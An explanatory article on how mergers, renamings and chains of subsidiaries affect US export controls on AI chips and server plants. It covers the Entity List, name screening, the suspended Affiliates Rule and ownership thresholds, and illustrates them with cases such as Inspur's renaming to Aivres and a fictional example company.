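# How mergers and renamings hide who controls AI chip and server factories

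## How export controls identify who is behind a factory

Export controls on AI hardware are government rules about who may receive advanced chips, the machines that make them and the servers that contain them. The United States has the most extensive controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They apply to many sales between foreign companies because so much of the world's chip industry depends on American technology.

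Most of these rules depend on facts about a company. An exporter checks who the customer is, who owns it and where the owner has its head office, and the answers determine whether the goods need a licence. But a plant can go through a merger, take a new name and move onto a different company's books while the same people run the same machines in the same building. Whether a control still applies to the plant afterwards depends on which fact about the plant the control is based on.

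### Who makes AI hardware, and who owns the plants

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, divide the making of AI hardware into design, manufacturing and server assembly. Large American companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design. The next step, fabrication, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in plants called fabs. Asian firms run most fabs, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung, although some new American fabs have started production with public money. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, 92 percent of leading-edge fabrication of logic chips (the kind that do the calculating) takes place in Taiwan. That figure comes from a 2021 study, so the new American fabs have probably lowered it slightly.

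An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share that market. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one working part, and TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips use. In the rest of the packaging industry, contractors do much of the work for chip companies that have no packaging plants.

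Carpinelli and colleagues call server assembly much harder to trace than the other stages, partly because a server has so many components and partly because assembly happens in Asia, the United States and places near the data centres, such as Mexico. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo sell servers under their own brands. Quanta, Inventec, Foxconn (legally Hon Hai) and Wiwynn, which began as a spin-off from the server maker Wistron, build servers that carry another company's brand or no brand the public would recognise.

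The plants that make NVIDIA's products belong to many different companies, and NVIDIA owns almost none of them, although the public thinks of it as the maker of AI chips. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company as "fabless", meaning that it has no fabs and hires others for every phase of manufacturing. NVIDIA buys wafers from foundries (fabs that work to order) such as TSMC and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished goods.

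Many export controls target China. It has large capacity in older generations of chips, in assembly and testing, and in electronics manufacturing, but still faces constraints in several advanced segments, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The stages that are hardest for a newcomer to enter have a few well-known owners, such as TSMC, so it is easy to tell who runs those factories. Identification is harder in ordinary packaging, testing and server assembly, where there are more firms and more of them are obscure.

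### Four facts about one plant

Asking who is behind a factory can mean asking where it is, which company holds it, who owns that company's shares, or who controls it by deciding what the plant makes and for whom. The company that holds the factory is a legal person with its own registration that owns or rents the building, employs the staff and signs for deliveries. Control usually goes with a majority of the shares, but a contract, a shareholders' agreement or a few board seats can give it to someone else.

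Most of the difficulty in identifying who is behind a factory comes from the idea of a legal person. The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and run up debts in its own name. A subsidiary is a company in which another company, the parent, holds most or all of the shares. In law, the parent owns those shares but not the subsidiary's factory, and it is not the customer when the factory orders a machine. Corporate groups create subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, such as tax, local law and limiting the losses a failed venture can cause the rest of the group, so having dozens of them is no sign that a group has something to hide.

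Ostrell Holdings, a fictional company headquartered in Helsinki, has two subsidiaries and three plants.

| Plant | Where it stands | Legal person that holds it | Who owns that legal person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | Porto, Portugal | Ostrell Packaging | Ostrell Holdings, 100% | The board in Helsinki |
| Chip testing | Braga, Portugal | Ostrell Packaging | Ostrell Holdings, 100% | The board in Helsinki |
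| Server assembly | Monterrey, Mexico | Ostrell Servers | Ostrell Holdings, 70%; a Mexican partner, 30% | The Mexican partner, whose agreement with Ostrell lets it appoint the manager |

In Monterrey, an agreement puts the Mexican partner in charge even though another company owns the majority. A list of shareholders would show both companies and which one owns more, but not the agreement.

### Lists of named parties

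The simplest form of control is a list of names, and the main American one is the Entity List. BIS first published it in February 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), the grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed party goods covered by its entry needs a licence, and BIS's most common policy is to presume that it will refuse one. Many entries cover everything that falls under the export regulations, including ordinary items.

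A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which parties to add to the list. It must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to change or remove one, so correcting an entry after a company has changed appears to require more agreement than adding a new one.

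The exporter must check the names the government supplies against every party to a sale: the buyer, any freight forwarder, the recipient and the final user. BIS calls a near match on name or address a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter must look into before shipping, for example by comparing company officers, lines of business and contact details. The agency expects exporters to use some common sense about spelling, and would treat "Queens Road East" and "Queens Street East" in Hong Kong as one address if the rest matched.

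The list applies to legal persons. A branch or operating division has no legal existence apart from its company, so the company's listing covers it whatever name it trades under. A separately incorporated subsidiary is a different legal person, and BIS states that the obligations "do not per se apply" to a listed company's subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. If BIS listed Ostrell Packaging, the restriction would cover the plants in Porto and Braga, because the company holds both. It would not cover Ostrell Servers or the parent in Helsinki. An exporter could still ship to Monterrey, though BIS would expect extra care to ensure the goods were not sent on to Portugal. Any company that acted as a front for Ostrell Packaging would probably be breaking the law itself.

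This is why the list has to name each company in a corporate family. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule from September of that year, added seven companies connected with the chip firm Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Four have "Fudan" in their names. A search for "Fudan" would have missed the other three, which are Shanghai Fukong Hualong Microsystem Technology, Shanghai Fuwei Xunjie Digital Technology and Sino IC Technology.

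In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS concluded that exempting legally distinct affiliates from a listed company's restrictions gave too little protection, because listed companies could set up new foreign companies faster than officials could easily name them. The document introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027, so the earlier standard still applies.

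As an exception to the focus on companies, BIS can list an address by itself if it sees a high risk that goods sent there will end up with the wrong people. A licence requirement then applies to any party that takes delivery there, whatever its name.

### Percentages, head offices and acquisitions

A test based on ownership percentage can cover subsidiaries without the government listing each one. The Treasury's sanctions office has used such a test for years. If sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, its property generally counts as blocked even if no official has named it. The test shifts research from the government to the exporter, who has to find the shareholdings of the customer and of each company above it. In drafting the Affiliates Rule, BIS acknowledged that this takes more work than searching for a name, particularly when a company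 on a government list is privately held and publishes little.

Another kind of test looks only at where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters. NVIDIA, for instance, needs a licence to sell chips above certain performance levels to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the customer itself is located. The seller again has to find this out. Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required data centres and foreign foundries to look into whether persons in those countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

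The same rule tightens what fabs and packaging contractors must assume when a chip designer without BIS approval brings them an advanced chip. They must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip, and the ways to rebut that presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A packaging plant may therefore have to check who is behind a chip designer while its own suppliers check who is behind the plant.

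Even rules based on location now partly use this test. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but BIS waives it, subject to reporting, for companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Two neighbouring plants in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if only one has a US-headquartered ultimate parent.

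Governments review an acquisition once, when ownership is about to change, whereas the other controls involve checking a company whenever someone wants to ship to it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign acquisitions of American businesses for national security risk. It needs to know who the buyer is, who controls the buyer and what the target makes. The parties to the deal supply most of this information in a filing, which in many cases is voluntary.

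### A merger, a renaming and a plant sale

Take Ostrell as the table has it, with Ostrell Packaging on the Entity List, and let three things happen to it separately.

First, a group headquartered in Shenzhen buys all the shares of Ostrell Holdings, which the newspapers call a merger. The same two subsidiaries still hold the plants, and the same managers run them for the time being, but the chain of ownership now ends in Shenzhen. The sale doesn't affect the Entity List, which already included Ostrell Packaging and still doesn't include Ostrell Servers. Under the headquarters test, however, the Monterrey plant now needs a licence to buy NVIDIA's best chips, which it didn't need the day before the sale, although the Mexican partner still appoints the manager. If the Shenzhen group were itself on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would also cover Ostrell Servers through the group's 70 percent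 stake, but only once the rule's suspension ended. CFIUS would have no role unless Ostrell had a business in the United States.

Next, Ostrell Packaging changes its name to Douro Advanced Assembly. The four facts in the table (place, legal person, owner and decision-maker) stay the same. The restriction still legally applies, because the listed person still exists. But until BIS adds the new name to the entry, an exporter who types it into a screening tool gets no match, and has to notice from the address or the directors' names that this is the same company. The headquarters and ownership tests work as before, provided that whoever applies them has identified the right company.

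The plant sale changes the effect of the listing the most. Ostrell Packaging sells the Braga site, with its machines and contracts, to Minho Test, a new Portuguese company that belongs to the former plant manager. The plant now has a different legal person running it and a different owner, but the building and quite possibly everyone in it are the same. Minho Test is not on the Entity List and has no listed parent, so the restriction stays with Ostrell Packaging, which still has its Porto site. A careful exporter would see that the Braga address matches a listed one and would have to make sure that Minho Test is not Ostrell Packaging under another name and will not pass goods back to it. If BIS had listed the Braga address itself, the licence requirement would have stayed with the building.

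Whether the restriction should follow the plant to its new owner depends on why BIS listed the seller. If BIS acted because Ostrell's directors had passed equipment to a forbidden customer, an honest buyer in Braga has done nothing wrong, and restricting the plant makes little sense. If BIS was worried about what the plant can do and for whom, the sale has removed the restriction without addressing that worry. A list of legal persons suits the first concern far better than the second, and an exporter reading an entry often cannot tell which concern led BIS to list the company.

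## What a change of name or ticker does to a control list

Someone has to notice that a customer is a listed company before anyone can argue about whether a restriction should follow a plant. This is mostly done by text search. The exporter enters the customer's name into a program that compares it with the names on the government's lists, and an employee reviews the results. The US government offers a free tool for this, the Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. Large exporters tend to buy commercial software that runs the same comparison on every order.

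### How screening works and where it fails

An exact comparison would miss "Company Limited" when the list has "Co., Ltd.", so screening programs usually strip out capitals, punctuation and legal endings first and then score how alike the remaining names are. A common measure is edit distance, the number of letters you have to add, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the March BIS rule that added twelve parties to the list, refers to Suma Technology in its explanation but spells the name "Suma Techology" in the entry itself. The edit distance is one, so any decent program will treat the two as the same name.

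The exporter decides how much difference between names to tolerate. A strict setting misses real matches, while a loose one gives the employee too many false ones, because words like "Systems", "Electronic" and "Technology" appear in thousands of company names.

A search that compares spelling can't match a translated name. The Chinese server maker that trades abroad as Inspur is 浪潮 at home, which is romanized as "Langchao" and means roughly "wave" or "tide". "Wave" and "Inspur" have no letters in common. BIS therefore lists variants as aliases, including eight for Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's Shenzhen-listed unit. Among them are IEIT Systems, Wave Electronic Information Industry and Chao Chao Electronic Information Industry. Three others begin with Incumber, Incubic and Incorphor, which look more like machine translation errors than names anyone chose. A search will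 find any of these aliases on an invoice, but they don't cover a name the company adopts later until BIS amends the entry.

An exporter who finds no match for a company's name might still find one for its address. The same entry lists nineteen addresses, and at least three of them seem to be the same place, number 1036 on a street in Jinan that appears as Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road. An address match is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a connection, because several firms can share one office tower and a new occupant may have nothing to do with the old one. Companies also move, so a missing match proves very little.

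Screening can also fail when no name has changed, because it happens at one link of a supply chain and the goods then move to the next. NVIDIA sells largely through nearly a thousand firms that it calls partners, 123 of them in China. One Chinese partner, Shandong Yiran Information Technology, told a reporter that it follows a list of banned customers that NVIDIA supplies, based on a Commerce Department list. Yet Noah Berman's *Nvidia's Partner Problem*, in The Wire China, reports that at least 23 partners had won contracts to supply Chinese universities or companies that the American government links to China's military. The Suzhou subsidiary of one partner, the server maker AMAX, won a tender for four NVIDIA chips from Beihang University, which has been on the Entity List for 25 years. The procurement records show only who won, so the chips may never have arrived, but Beihang was identifiable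 as the buyer under its own name.

### Names, tickers and registration numbers

A ticker is the short code under which a company's shares trade. A company can change its ticker, as it can change its name, and an exchange can later give the old ticker to another company. Registries also give companies persistent identifiers, numbers that stay the same when the name or ticker changes.

Financial regulators introduced the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, after struggling in the 2008 crisis to work out which companies owed what to whom. It works across countries, and its public record can include the parent companies that consolidate the holder's accounts. Since 2015, Chinese authorities have given every company and institution registered on the mainland an 18-character Unified Social Credit Code. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator,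 gives each company that files with it a number called the Central Index Key.

| Label | The company changes its name | Another company buys it and keeps it as a subsidiary | Another company absorbs it and it ceases to exist | It sells a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Changes | Often stays for a while | Goes, unless the buyer adopts it | The plant takes the new holder's name |
| Ticker | Often changes | Goes, and may pass to another company | Goes, and may pass to another company | No change |
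| LEI | Stays | Stays | Ends, with a pointer to the successor | Stays with the seller |
| Unified Social Credit Code | Stays | Stays | Ends | Stays with the seller |
| SEC company number | Stays | Stays, though filings usually stop | Remains only on old filings | Stays with the seller |

A name search can fail after a company is renamed, but all three numbers stay the same. They don't help track a plant through a sale, because they stay with the seller.

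These identifiers also leave out many companies. Many get an LEI only when a regulator requires one for financial trading. A Chinese group's subsidiary in California or Hong Kong has no Unified Social Credit Code, and if it is privately held, it probably has no SEC number either. Often a company's only identifier is its number in the local company registry.

SEC numbers are not always more stable than tickers. When Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet, in 2015, the parent received a new SEC number, but the shares kept their old tickers. A table keyed on SEC numbers would show one company stopping and another starting, a break that would not appear in a table keyed on tickers.

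Screening is also harder because the Entity List doesn't use these registration numbers. Its entries for the Inspur companies give only names, aliases and addresses. The Treasury's sanctions list often does include registration numbers, including Chinese codes.

### Two companies called Coherent

A change of ticker can damage a set of records even when it is lawful and fully disclosed. II-VI Incorporated, a Pennsylvania maker of optical materials, bought Finisar on 24 September 2019. Finisar made optical transceivers, plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between servers over glass fibre. AI data centres need them in large numbers. On 1 July 2022 II-VI bought Coherent, Inc., a Californian laser maker whose shares traded as COHR. On 8 September 2022 II-VI renamed itself Coherent Corp. and changed its own ticker from IIVI to COHR.

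After both purchases, the acquired company continued to exist as a subsidiary. So from September 2022, two legal entities were called Coherent, and one owned the other.

| Period | Ticker | Company | SEC number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1 July 2022 | COHR | Coherent, Inc., the laser maker | 21510 |
| Until 7 September 2022 | IIVI | II-VI Incorporated | 820318 |
| From 8 September 2022 | COHR | Coherent Corp., formerly II-VI | 820318 |

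If an analyst's table of companies and factories uses the ticker as its key, the entry for COHR joins the laser maker's record up to 2022 to II-VI's record afterwards. The company then appears to have more than tripled in size in two years, from sales of about $1.5 billion in Coherent, Inc.'s 2021 financial year to about $5.2 billion in Coherent Corp.'s 2023 financial year. A search for the plants COHR held in 2020 leaves out those of Finisar, which II-VI had bought the year before. The record for IIVI ends in September 2022, as if the company had failed.

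Tracking companies by SEC number fixes most of this, because number 820318 stayed the same through both purchases and the renaming. But the number doesn't show that company 21510 became a subsidiary of company 820318, so the table also needs a record of who owned whom and from what date.

If a government had put II-VI on a control list in 2021, the restriction would have outlasted the old name, as with Ostrell Packaging, but a search for "Coherent Corp." in 2023 would have found nothing. If an official had then added "Coherent" to the entry as an alias, a search would have caught the parent but also flagged the laser subsidiary, which the listing never covered. A registration number in the entry would have made both mistakes unlikely.

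### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

The Coherent case is only a record-keeping problem. Inspur's is harder because the renaming followed a listing, and the renamed business kept handling the goods the controls targeted.

BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List on 2 March 2023. The group is one of China's largest server makers, and the American government says that it helped to build supercomputers for the Chinese military. About two months later its Californian business changed its name from Inspur Systems to Aivres Systems, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted on the blog Law in Action. An Aivres sign replaced the Inspur one at the Silicon Valley premises, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026). Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), a news-agency summary of the New York Times investigation,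 reports that the offices and workforce stayed the same.

The name change was at first visible in public filings. In August 2023 the interim report of the Shenzhen-listed unit, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, called its wholly owned American distributor Aivres Systems, while an earlier filing had called it Inspur Systems. In December the House Committee on Foreign Affairs urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned firms. The listed unit's annual report for 2023, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations, according to a chronology in Asia Times.

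On 25 March 2025 BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list. It listed five under China, including two whose names identify them as Hong Kong companies, and the sixth was Inspur Taiwan. BIS said that they had contributed to Inspur's military supercomputers, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods, and set a policy of refusing licences. BIS's rule does not name Aivres, although the excerpt on Law in Action reads as though it does.

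### Where the servers went

The Wall Street Journal traced one Aivres sale in November 2025. Aivres bought NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the most advanced then on sale, and built them into 32 server racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the sale covered roughly 2,300. Aivres sold the racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat bought them after Aivres helped it line up a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to train AI models for finance and scientific research. INF Tech told the newspaper that it does no military research and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive said that every foreign customer goes through the same checks, whether American or Chinese.

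Accounts of the Journal's story disagree about where the racks ended up. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* reports that they were installed in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that an Indonesian firm runs them in Jakarta and rents out their computing power. The Jakarta version is much more plausible. PC Gamer itself reports that export lawyers told the Journal the arrangement complied with the rules, which they could hardly have said about an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, a sale like this would now need a licence.

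For comparison with the Indonesian sale, *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips* (New York Times, 6 September 2026) found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. The article draws on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and on visits to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. The exports averaged around $240 million a month over the 23 months and continued for almost a year after BIS listed the six subsidiaries.

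Here too, summaries don't clearly distinguish shipping servers from renting them out. Prokerala reports that the servers went on to China. Asia Times reports that they serve Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) identifies the buyers as Megaspeed and Aolani, two firms in Malaysia that sell cloud computing to those customers. Most of the evidence points to rented access. But according to Asia Times, the Journal also reported that some Aivres-built servers physically reached China, which would be much more serious if true.

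NVIDIA's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the company does not support diversion of its products and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to ensure sales comply with the rules. In the Indonesian case, a spokesman had said that NVIDIA's compliance team evaluates partners before they receive any products. Neither answer deals with ownership. NVIDIA declined to tell The Wire China how it vets its partners in general.

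### Who owns Aivres now

No published account gives a complete and current ownership chain for Aivres. In March 2025 the Journal reported, citing corporate records, that Inspur Electronic Information Industry owned all of Aivres and that Inspur Group owned a third of Inspur Electronic. PC Gamer's version of the November story is consistent with that, saying that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Asia Times simplifies the same story, saying that Inspur holds a 33 percent stake in Aivres.

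If Inspur owns a third of Aivres, it is a minority shareholder, but if it owns a third of Aivres's parent, Inspur Electronic, then Aivres is a full subsidiary of a company that has been on the Entity List since March 2025. The second, more detailed version is probably more reliable, because the first reads like a hurried summary of it, though the records behind the second may be out of date.

Other claims have weaker evidence. A columnist on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney says that Aivres stopped being a subsidiary of the Shenzhen-listed unit and became a sister company. That would explain why Aivres vanished from the reports, but the columnist was also arguing that sanctions on Aivres would not hurt the unit's shares. Some Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned enterprise that isn't on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres. Asia Times reports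 this claim but notes that the commentators cite no official announcement. It should count as a rumour until a registry entry or company filing confirms it.

### The new name or the separate company?

One way to test whether Inspur got round the control list by changing its name is to change one thing at a time.

Legally, the Californian company was outside Inspur Group's listing because it was separately incorporated, not because it changed its name from Inspur Systems to Aivres. BIS's position is that a listing does not in itself extend to subsidiaries, so NVIDIA could lawfully have gone on selling to the company under its old name. If the business had only ever been a branch of Inspur Group, the listing would have covered it under any name.

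It also mattered that Aivres was American. An export licence is for goods that leave the country or move around abroad, and chips that arrive at a server maker in California have done neither. BIS may not even be able to put such a company on the Entity List. The law it cites as its authority provides for a list of "foreign persons", and the export regulations don't count a company incorporated in the United States as foreign. That would explain why BIS listed Inspur Taiwan but not Aivres, and it is at least as good an explanation as officials losing track of Aivres. According to Asia Times, the one-third stake kept Aivres clear of the 50 percent test in the Affiliates Rule, but that rule covers foreign companies, so the stake may not have been decisive.

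The rules did apply when Aivres shipped servers abroad, but they depended on who received them. The recipient, Indosat, was not on the list and had no Chinese parent. BIS might have had a case if Inspur Group had been a party to the shipments, or if Aivres had known that the servers would end up with someone on the list. The government has not accused Aivres or the other Californian company in the CBS News investigation below of wrongdoing, as the news digest AIAIAI.FYI notes in *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California firms* (2026).

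The new name probably helped the company, though mostly with people other than NVIDIA. Inspur had been a major NVIDIA customer for years, and it is hard to believe that NVIDIA didn't know who Aivres was. A freight forwarder, a bank or a data centre operator in Jakarta might have had little to rely on except a name search. "Inspur Systems" would have come up as a near match for Inspur Group, which is a red flag. "Aivres" has an edit distance of six from "Inspur", the maximum for two six-letter names, so a search would have found no resemblance. This is inference, since nobody has published what any of those firms searched for. The change also split the company's records between two names, whereas the COHR ticker joined two sets of records under one. Someone reading trade records under "Inspur Systems" would see the business fade out in 2023 and would need to know about the renaming to keep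 following it.

CBS News named Aivres and RiCloud AI in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November. The report drew on research by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. RiCloud AI, based in San Jose, is a useful comparison because it had no control-list entry to escape. It belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen-based group, and is an NVIDIA "preferred partner", which allows it to buy NVIDIA's high-end chips. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, a whiskey business in Taiwan has agreed to rent servers with NVIDIA chips from RiCloud AI for $120 million, although the whiskey business earned only $609,000 in profit last year. The contract is worth nearly 200 times that profit, so an exporter might reasonably ask who was going to use the machines, though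 this doesn't prove that anything improper happened.

Yuxing discloses its American business. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and Yuxing InfoTech's *2025 Annual Report* lists a San Jose address among its places of business, alongside Shenzhen, Beijing and Zhongshan. Set-top boxes brought in about two-thirds of its revenue that year. In a stock exchange announcement, Yuxing InfoTech described RiCloud Corp. as an indirect wholly owned subsidiary, which received permission in February 2022 to occupy a newly built American data centre. RiCloud Corp. and RiCloud AI Inc. may be separate legal entities. The shared word in their names suggests a connection, but proving it takes a registry number or a filing that mentions both.

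RiCloud AI and Aivres had much the same access to NVIDIA's chips, even though Aivres had changed its name after a listing and RiCloud AI had no need to. Better aliases on the Entity List would have made Aivres easier to spot, but they would not have helped with RiCloud AI. None of the coverage places Yuxing on the list, so BIS has no entry to add an alias to.

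## Ownership thresholds and how chains of subsidiaries are counted

An ownership test extends the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owns enough of, so governments must decide what percentage is enough and how to measure ownership held through several companies. A difference of one percentage point can determine whether a factory may buy American equipment.

### Treasury's 50 percent rule

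American regulators usually set the ownership threshold at 50 percent, a figure that comes from financial sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property is blocked, meaning Americans must freeze it and may not deal with the owner. If blocked people or companies own at least half of another company, that company is blocked too.

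OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) changed how OFAC treats a company with several blocked owners. OFAC had previously looked at each owner separately, so if one blocked businessman had 30 percent of a company and another had 25 percent, neither owned half. Since 2014 it has added the holdings together, so this company is blocked because its blocked owners hold a combined 55 percent.

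Control without majority ownership does not trigger the rule, except in a few programmes with broader tests, such as the one for Cuba. OFAC advises caution with a company that a blocked person controls by other means or owns a large minority stake in, and warns that it may list the company later. Until it does, Americans can generally deal with the company as long as the blocked person isn't a party to the deal.

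### Six weeks in force

BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, uses OFAC's ownership threshold and also adds owners' stakes together. The rule applies this test to the Entity List, BIS's Military End-User List of companies tied to foreign armed forces, and certain people and companies that OFAC had blocked (Federal Register, 2025). It immediately covered Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker wholly owned by the listed Chinese company Wingtech. The next day, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions.

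The rule extends restrictions from a listed company only to the companies it owns. If BIS listed Ostrell Packaging, the fictional Portuguese company from the earlier example, the rule would cover any foreign company it owned, but not its parent in Helsinki or its sister company in Monterrey. BIS does, however, advise exporters to be careful with the parents of listed companies.

The rule also changed where a listing applies, which may matter as much for server makers as the percentage does. Previously, nearly all entries covered a company only in the country under which BIS had listed it. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, though legally the same company, was not covered unless BIS had listed the office too or the goods were meant for the company in China. The Affiliates Rule made every entry apply in all foreign countries. Now that the rule is suspended, the old limit applies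 again.

The rule was in force for 42 days before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* explains that the suspension followed negotiations with China in which both governments made concessions. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and the rule was still suspended on 6 December 2026.

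Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry extended its own suspension by two months on the same day, as part of carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension as part of the truce. The BIS document doesn't mention China, but the matching dates leave little doubt that the rule has become a bargaining tool. The suspension is therefore not evidence of whether the rule worked. BIS received 29 public comments and has put off considering them until it next revises the rule.

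If BIS does nothing, the rule will return in January, possibly more abruptly than when it was introduced. In 2025 BIS issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that let exporters keep delivering to newly covered companies in more than 40 countries, including Taiwan, Singapore and Mexico, and to some joint ventures elsewhere. That licence has an expiry date of 1 December 2025, so exporters could not use it when the rule returns unless BIS issues a new one.

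### Counting through a chain

Neither the Affiliates Rule nor Treasury's rule measures a holding that runs through several companies by multiplying the percentages. If a listed firm owns half of A, and A owns half of B, multiplying gives the listed firm a 25 percent economic share of B, which is the part of B's profits that would reach it if every company paid out everything it earned.

The exporter starts at the top of the ownership chain and tests one company at a time, adding up the shares held by listed firms and by companies the rule already covers. If the total is 50 percent or more, the rule covers that company too, and its full stake in the next company down the chain counts toward that company's total. If the total is lower, none of its stake counts. Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson (2025), in *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, call this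 the "light switch" principle.

In the table, L and M are on the Entity List, while A and B are foreign companies that are not.

| Who owns what | Share that counts | Economic share of listed firms | Does the rule cover the last company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | 0% of B | 49% | Almost certainly not |
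| L owns 30% of A, and M owns 25% of A | 55% of A | 55% | Yes |
| L owns 50% of A and 10% of B, and A owns 40% of B | 50% of B | 30% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of A and 40% of B, and A owns 60% of B | 40% of B | 69% | Almost certainly not |

The first row matches an example in Treasury's guidance, which Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces. BIS gives a slightly longer example, in which two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third company, exactly 50 percent together, and the third company owns half of a fourth. The rule covers the fourth company, although the listed companies' combined economic share of it is only 25 percent. If a listed company owns half of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owns half of the next, the listed company's economic share of the last one is 6.25 percent, and the rule still covers it.

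The answers in the 49 percent rows are less certain because BIS's rule has no example of a chain in which a company falls below the threshold. Treasury's method is clear, and Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that such a company is left out of later calculations and its holdings are not attributed to its minority owners. BIS's text suggests the same method, since it counts holdings that run through unlisted companies "subject to restrictions based upon their ownership", which a company at 49 percent is not. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Introduces New Affiliates Rule* concludes that BIS uses Treasury's approach. Davis Polk, another law firm, says only that this appears likely, because BIS's published answers to questions don't repeat Treasury's guidance on the point.

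The last row of the table is Davis Polk's example. The listed firm would receive more than two-thirds of B's profits, but only its direct 40 percent stake counts. If it bought one more percent of A, A's stake in B would also count, and the counted share of B would rise from 40 percent to 100 percent.

A company can also cross the 50 percent threshold without any existing owner buying or selling shares. Suppose a listed firm holds 50 of a chip start-up's 100 shares, and the start-up raises money by issuing five new shares to an investor. The listed firm's 50 shares are now 47.6 percent of the company, and the restriction no longer applies. An exporter's finding about a customer's ownership therefore holds only for the date it was made, and young chip companies raise money often.

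### When the owners face different restrictions

An Entity List entry may cover every item under the export regulations or only certain controlled goods. When a company's listed owners face different restrictions, BIS chose to apply the strictest set to the company, no matter how small a stake the owner under those restrictions holds.

Kaniecki and colleagues describe a company owned 45 percent by a firm on the Military End-User List and 10 percent by a firm on the Entity List. Together the two stakes pass 50 percent, so the company faces Entity List restrictions, which are usually broader than those of the Military End-User List. Treasury generally adds up only stakes held by owners under the same type of sanctions, so here the Affiliates Rule goes further than the Treasury rule it is modeled on.

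This matters for AI hardware because of Huawei, the Chinese technology group. BIS has marked Huawei's entries with a footnote that extends American controls to many goods made abroad with American technology, which can include chips from a Taiwanese fab. If a company is already over the 50 percent threshold and Huawei owns even one percent of it, selling those goods to the company can require an American licence. A seller in Taiwan would then have to identify every listed shareholder, however small its stake, even after finding a majority owner.

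### When nobody can establish the percentage

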